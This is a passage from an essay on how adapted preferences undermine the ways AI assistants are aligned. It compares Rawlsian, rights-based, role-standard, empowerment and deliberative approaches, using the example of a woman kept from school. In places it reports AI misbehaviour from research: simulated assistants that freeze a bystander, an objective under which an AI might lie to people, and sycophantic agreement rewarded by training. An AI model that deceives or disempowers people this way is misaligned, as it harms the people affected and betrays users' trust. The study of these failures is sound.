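The United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) *Human Development Report 2025* applies the capability approach to AI on a global scale. It holds that development depends less on what AI can do than on the choices people have and can realise. In the foreword to the report's overview, *A matter of choice* (2025), UNDP head Achim Steiner warns that AI will further entrench existing injustices and divides if nobody addresses them. According to IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development*, the report calls for modernising education and health systems as an investment in "capabilities that count".

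The agency's best-known measure, the Human Development Index, combines life expectancy, schooling and income. These are mostly achievements, so a country's score doesn't distinguish a girl who turned down a school place from one who never had the chance. A national average also can't show what effect a particular AI system had. The report's survey evidence is no substitute, because although many people hoped to use AI for education, health or work within a year, a woman without a phone can still hope to use a health chatbot, and a woman who has given up hoping may need it more.

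In a much smaller study, Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, examined how people look up sexual and reproductive health information and what they could do after using particular tools. They identified which of eight of Nussbaum's ten capabilities each type of question involved, leaving out play and other species. Twelve people then researched one question each, such as whether birth control causes depression, using all three tools: Google Search, the now dated ChatGPT-4o mini, and Layla's Got You, a chatbot that matches keywords to fixed answers.

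The same feature often helped one person and hindered another, and an average satisfaction score would have hidden most of these differences. Google's list of sources let some participants judge what to trust, but others found it too much to read. ChatGPT's confident tone persuaded some to accept its answers unchecked, while a participant who was wary of AI wanted to inspect the sources. One woman trusted Layla's Got You because it told her to talk to a doctor. Another said that if she needed an answer in the middle of sex, she would ignore that advice and go to a different site.

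The study had only twelve participants, all in an English-language and mostly well-educated American setting, so it can't show how common these patterns are. It also relied on participants' assessments of their own capabilities and the researchers' interpretation of what they said. A person can feel in control after ten minutes with a chatbot and still be unable to get contraception. Someone used to bad clinics may also rate a mediocre tool highly, in which case adaptation would again affect the measurement. Researchers could guard against this by checking later whether participants got an appointment and, if not, whether they could have.

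Economists have begun to ask how to measure value if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, makes that work cheap. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, defines value as the difference something makes to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with a credible baseline. Satisfying a want that an AI system created doesn't automatically count as value. Under this theory, gains above certain minimum thresholds can't make up for leaving someone below them, and analysts have to disclose who gains, who loses and where each started.

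Ruan treats the choice of baseline as part of the valuation but has not yet proposed a formula. Much would depend on which baseline counts as credible, since a different one can turn a gain for Meera into a loss. The capability floor is useful because it avoids this choice. Whether she can get a basic education doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise.

A classic theorem says that, under certain conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) adapts this theorem. In its version, a person's welfare W(x, r, s) depends on her goods x, the rights r that affect her autonomy, and the institutions s around her. Losing the freedom to study could therefore lower Meera's welfare even if she had as much money as before.

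Yet Perrier's test of efficiency compares outcomes only under the same institutions, and it holds fixed any rights those institutions assign or protect. He notes that an outcome that is efficient under one set of institutions may be worse than what another set would allow. If the ban is one of the town's institutions, the market could pass his test with every girl still at home, because the test never compares that outcome with one where the school is open.

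## Other baselines: fair principles, rights, roles and freedom of action

The authorities that barred Meera from school could also set a capability threshold too low to help her. The philosopher John Rawls looked for a way to choose rules that nobody could tailor to their own advantage.

### Choosing without knowing your place

Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains, these people don't know their social status, race, gender, abilities, education or psychological dispositions. They know only what they have in common as free and equal people. Since any of them might turn out to be a girl, they all have a strong reason not to close the girls' school.

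*Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* sets out the two principles that Rawls thought people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. The first is that everyone should have the same basic liberties. The second is that inequalities are acceptable only if the better positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities do most for the least advantaged.

Rawls decided who is least advantaged by counting "primary goods", which people need whatever else they want. They include rights, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect. Suppose an assistant can help either Meera, who now rates her life at home 6, or a schoolboy who hates his lessons and rates his life 5. It helps the boy if it compares their ratings, but it helps Meera if it compares their primary goods, because she has far fewer opportunities.

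Elster pointed out that adapted preferences can still affect the result when officials weigh one primary good against another. If officials offer girls a monthly allowance instead of school and ask them how large it should be, a girl who has stopped wanting school may accept very little.

It is also unclear whether the principles bind private companies, because they apply to a society's basic institutions and philosophers disagree about whether companies are among them. If only institutions with legal force behind them count, the principles rule out the ban but don't directly cover a company whose assistant helps girls put up with it.

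### What people choose behind a veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested whether people who don't know their own position choose different principles for an AI. In five online studies, 2,508 participants each joined a group with three bots and harvested trees for money, on fields that ranged from sparse to dense. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that would add to the harvest. The assistant could collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields, or it could help whoever was worst off. Some participants knew their field when they chose, and others found out afterwards.

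In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as among people who knew their field. They were 2.6 times as high in a much larger second study, and 2.2 times as high in a third, where people steered characters around the fields. If half of those who knew their field had chosen to help the worst off, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did so.

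The veil still had an effect when the researchers told people that the other players were bots. It had no significant effect when they replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed people only charts of the results. People may need to see a principle in words before they consider whether it is fair.

Most participants behind the veil of ignorance told the AI to help the worst off, as Rawls would have predicted. Harsanyi had predicted that people would maximise the total. But participants had only two principles to choose from, and in some earlier experiments people favoured a mixture that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the rest.

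People behind the veil were also more likely to mention fairness when they explained their choice. In the first study, whether they mentioned it accounted for about half of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for less than 7%. But they gave these explanations after seeing the results, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

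Weidinger and colleagues then gave people a new field and asked what they would choose next time. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst off but would now earn more under the other principle, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. The next round was hypothetical, so keeping their choice did not reduce their earnings.

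The veil in these studies hid people's fields but not their beliefs or wants. That didn't matter there, because everyone wanted trees, but it would in Meera's town. A woman who believes that school is no use to girls could choose from behind this veil, knowing that she might turn out to be a girl, and still tell the AI to find school places for boys. Rawls's own veil would hide her dispositions too, but real people can't choose from behind it. Developers could instead fix in advance what the AI counts, such as years of schooling. The veil would then help people decide how to share out schooling, but not whether schooling matters.

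### Claims that nobody makes

In the talk *A Matter of Principle?*, which shares its title with a paper he wrote with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel (2025) proposes aligning AI with principles that come out of fair processes. Many developers want their models to follow people's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless. According to the University of Oxford's abstract, Gabriel argues that neither aim gives enough guidance to systems that deal with many different parties, or enough weight to the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects.

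Suppose Meera's brother asks the family's assistant for a timetable that gives him the phone every evening. Drawing one up would help him and would be honest, and the harm to Meera is easy to miss. An assistant that had to treat claims fairly would at least consider that she might want the phone too.

Adaptation is a problem for this approach because people who have stopped wanting something rarely claim it. If a process considers only the claims people make, Jayamma's claim to equal pay never comes up. The organisers would have to let others raise it for her. She should then be able to say that they have misunderstood her, but if she simply withdraws the claim, the process again has no claim to equal pay to consider.

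### Human rights as a minimum

Gabriel's earlier paper explored three ways to identify fair principles for AI, including the veil of ignorance and building on the wide agreement about human rights. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, with 48 countries in favour, none against and eight abstaining. Article 26 gives everyone a right to education and makes elementary schooling free and compulsory.

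The declaration's content therefore comes from an agreement between governments, and most of Africa, then under colonial rule, had no vote. But non-Western delegates also shaped the text. Hansa Mehta of India, for example, got the drafters to change "all men" to "all human beings" in the first article.

Adapted preferences barely affect this standard. The ban violated Meera's right to education even if she never wanted to go to school. An assistant that tells her so gives her the idea that Jayamma lacked. The assistant could also refuse to help officials compile a list of girls to turn away, and tell Meera who might help her challenge the ban.

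Rights are less help in deciding what would be good for Meera now. Her duties and pleasures at home matter a great deal to whether she should use her right to education, even though they don't affect whether she has it. The right also gets weaker with age. A later treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, requires governments to encourage basic education only "as far as possible" for people who missed primary school. Article 26 of the Universal Declaration also gives parents a prior right to choose what kind of education their children get. Meera's parents could not use this to justify keeping her out of school altogether, but they could use it to choose a school that taught her little besides housework.

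### The standards of a good assistant

People can say what makes a good nurse without knowing what each patient prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to judge AI similarly, by standards that suit its role. They suggest several for a general-purpose assistant. It should not presume to know what a person wants. When she faces a hard choice, it should help her make an informed one without deciding for her which option is best. It should let her values develop without manipulating them, and it should respect other people's interests as well as hers. Her preferences still count, but as evidence of what she values.

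An assistant that met these standards would tell Meera that the school had reopened, answer her questions and leave the decision to her. The standards are less clear about how hard the assistant should try to revive her interest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let her values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but they concede that it isn't obvious how to tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones.

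They want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its standards. As the earlier bargaining example showed, an agreement that benefits everyone can still preserve an unfair start, and they accept that mutual benefit may not be enough. Perhaps the parties must begin from a fair position, or be able to justify the standards to each other on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Otherwise, Meera's town might agree that a good assistant never encourages a woman to leave the house.

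They also warn that if most raters don't notice some form of discrimination, giving every rater equal weight will build it into the system. One remedy they discuss is to pick raters from the people the discrimination affects most, who tend to know most about it. Adaptation can make this remedy fail, because the girls who know most about life under the ban are also the most likely to have stopped minding it. Women who went to school before the ban, or who have moved to a town without one, might be better raters.

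Another remedy is to use the standards that people would agree on under fair conditions. But working out those standards is hardly easier than working out what Meera would want if there had never been a ban.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think little is lost if people can't agree, as long as an AI system has little effect on anyone but its user, since each person can run their own. This would work for two neighbours who disagree about girls' schooling, but not for Meera and her brother, who share a phone.

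### The reasons behind a preference

A preference ranking can show that someone puts her career before her relationships, but not whether she does so out of ambition or social pressure. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose "thick models of value", which would also represent people's reasons and the connections between their values.

A thick model might record that Meera rates housework 6 because it is how she looks after her children. The assistant could then point out that learning to read would let her check the dose on a child's medicine. With only the rating, the assistant couldn't have appealed to this thing she already cares about.

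Edelman and colleagues also want these models to distinguish changes in values that a person would endorse on reflection from changes caused by outside pressure. Meera's case blurs this distinction, because the pressure of the ban may have produced values that she now endorses. The researchers would also count something as a value if most people would recognise it as a legitimate one. In Meera's town, most people might recognise modesty in a girl but not ambition. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", so it is too early to know how large these problems would be in practice.

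They contrast thick models with values written as ordinary text, which is how AI companies currently set out the behaviour they want. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to be sycophantic, which means not flattering users or agreeing with them just to please them. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection.

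Both documents therefore reject approval as the measure of a good answer. An assistant that followed them would not praise Meera's decision to stay at home just because she would like to hear it. But adapted preferences could still shape her reflection, since she may think about her reliance on the assistant, or about her life at home, and sincerely endorse it. "Long-term flourishing" could include learning to read, but the model has to infer that. Edelman and colleagues complain that developers who write values as text have to keep revising them as vague principles fail in new situations.

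A model may also fail to follow a written instruction. In the study of Claude conversations, the reward model did little to discourage disempowering answers.

### Measuring freedom of action

Some computer scientists have tried to avoid deciding which goals are worthwhile. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant should increase a person's control over her surroundings instead of guessing what she wants. They used a measure called empowerment:

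empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

A is what she does over the next few steps and S′ is the state of the world afterwards. H(S′) is how uncertain that state is, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is how uncertain it remains once we know what she did. The difference, the mutual information, is how much we learn about that state from knowing her actions. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions.

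If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach, so eight states give 3 bits and two give 1 bit.

During the ban, Meera can only do housework, which gives her 0 bits. Opening the school gives her 1 bit. If the school admits half its applicants by lottery, she gets only 0.32 bits, because applying no longer determines whether she attends. The formula doesn't use her ratings, so opening the school adds as many bits after nine years of the ban as on the first day.

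But the measure also leaves out everything else about the value of her options. If a charity leaves the school shut and gives her four aprons in different colours, she can reach four states, which gives her 2 bits, twice as many as she would get from the school. Developers could tell the program to ignore aprons, but they would then be deciding which options matter, much as Nussbaum does with her list.

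Empowerment is also hard to compute. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses "effective empowerment", which measures the mutual information for the way a person actually behaves instead of the maximum over all the ways they could behave. The measure therefore depends on the person's preferences again. In the choice model from earlier, with β set to 1, the adapted Meera would choose an open school about 12% of the time, so opening it gives her 0.53 bits of effective empowerment. With her first ratings, she would choose it 99% of the time and gain only 0.06 bits.

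The measure therefore gives the lowest value to opening the school for the girl who most wants to go. When the result of every action is certain, effective empowerment is just how unpredictable her choice is. A system that averages over many users with different aims would have less of this problem, because some would go to school and others would stay at home.

### Leaving decisions to people

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code. When the next few lines of a program are predictable, writing them gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out. Ellis and colleagues therefore trained an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. They trained it on the longest continuations to which a language model assigned a high enough probability.

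Eighteen programmers compared this assistant with one that had no such training. It made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and the programmers accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant. They also deleted less of the code they had accepted, and 14 of the 18 said they preferred it. Most of this evidence is about what users liked, even though the training is meant as an alternative to relying on preferences. But in simulations, another AI model played the programmer and solved far more problems with the trained assistant.

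The method suits boilerplate code, which programmers are glad not to write. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending it to assistants that automatically take actions a person would predictably take. In their simulations, an action counted as predictable above a probability of about 80%. The adapted Meera would turn down a school place about 88% of the time, so an assistant with the same cut-off would decline it for her without asking.

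### When helping one person costs another

An assistant that increases its user's freedom can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that helped one user on a small grid with walls and movable boxes, while a bystander pursued their own goals. They tried 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random.

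Assistants trained to empower the user disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistants' abilities. Assistants trained to infer the user's goals did so in 49% to 96%. The 96% came from assistants that could freeze the bystander and often did so when the bystander came near the user.

In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant did not move the box trapping them because the user had no reason to go there. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on the baseline. The bystander is worse off than with an assistant that acts at random, which would sometimes move the box, but no worse off than with an assistant that does nothing. Similarly, by the status quo baseline, Meera's brother's assistant does her no harm if it ignores her.

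Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested this in 106 layouts where an assistant that empowered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* deals with some of these problems. It measures a person's power by how likely she would be to reach each goal she might have, if she had that goal. Meera can therefore gain from the open school even if she never goes. If she could certainly reach any one of k goals, she has log₂ k bits of power.

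The measure also gives extra weight to people with little power, and a parameter ξ sets how much. If people have 1 bit each and ξ = 4, no gain to 15 of them, however large, could make up for another person losing their only bit. An AI with this objective would not bar Meera from school to benefit her brother if school and housework were her only options.

The aprons remain a problem because all goals count equally. According to the paper, such an AI might also give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them reach their goals. For example, it might tell every woman in town that the others were about to enrol. That could well fill the school, but each woman would have based her decision on a lie.

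### Questioning a preference together

In Khader's method, which she calls deliberative perfectionism, aid workers examine a suspect preference together with the person who has it. The method is perfectionist because they may judge the preference by an idea of what a flourishing life includes. She keeps that idea general so that people from different cultures can agree on it.

Suppose an assistant suspects that Meera has adapted, and asks her about an ordinary day. It learns that she can't read medicine labels, so she guesses her son's dose. It also learns that she would be embarrassed to sit among twelve-year-olds at the school, and that lessons start when she is cooking. She and the assistant settle on evening reading lessons with a neighbour. If the assistant had learned instead that she reads well and had thought carefully about the school, it should have dropped its suspicion.

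Unlike the other candidates, this procedure can produce a remedy nobody had thought of, and it gives Meera a chance to correct the assistant. But it depends on an honest discussion. Meera may agree with the assistant out of politeness, or it may agree with her because its training rewarded approval. An aid worker who spends months in the town can talk to Meera's neighbours and see what happens when Meera speaks up, while an assistant usually has only her account. An assistant that asked a million women the same question could also change what their communities consider normal without those communities having discussed it.

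The procedure also can't open the school if it is still shut. The council owes Meera an open school, whatever she and the assistant decide about her evenings.

The table compares the candidates in the case where the school has reopened and Meera has adapted:

| Candidate | What it measures | Where its content comes from | How adapted preferences can return | What an assistant would do for Meera |
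|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls's principles | Liberties, opportunities and other primary goods | Choice behind a veil | When people weigh one good against another | Give her priority for help because she has few opportunities |
| Fair treatment of claims | Whether people can justify the AI to those it affects | Fair processes | People don't claim what they have stopped wanting | Consider her interests even when her brother is the user |
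| Human rights | Whether she has a guaranteed minimum | Agreements between governments | She may not use or assert her rights | Tell her that the ban violated her rights |
| Role standards | Whether it acts as a good assistant should | Negotiation among those with a stake | Through the people who negotiate | Tell her about the school and leave the choice to her |
| Thick models of value | Her values and the reasons for them | What she and others recognise as values | Her reasons may have adapted too | Connect reading with things she cares about |
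| Empowerment | How much her actions affect what happens | Information theory and a choice of which states to count | Through her behaviour, in the effective version | Keep the school open to her, or give her more aprons |
| Khader's procedure | Whether a preference fits basic flourishing | A general idea of flourishing and discussion with her | She may defend an adapted preference | Ask about her life and look for a remedy with her |
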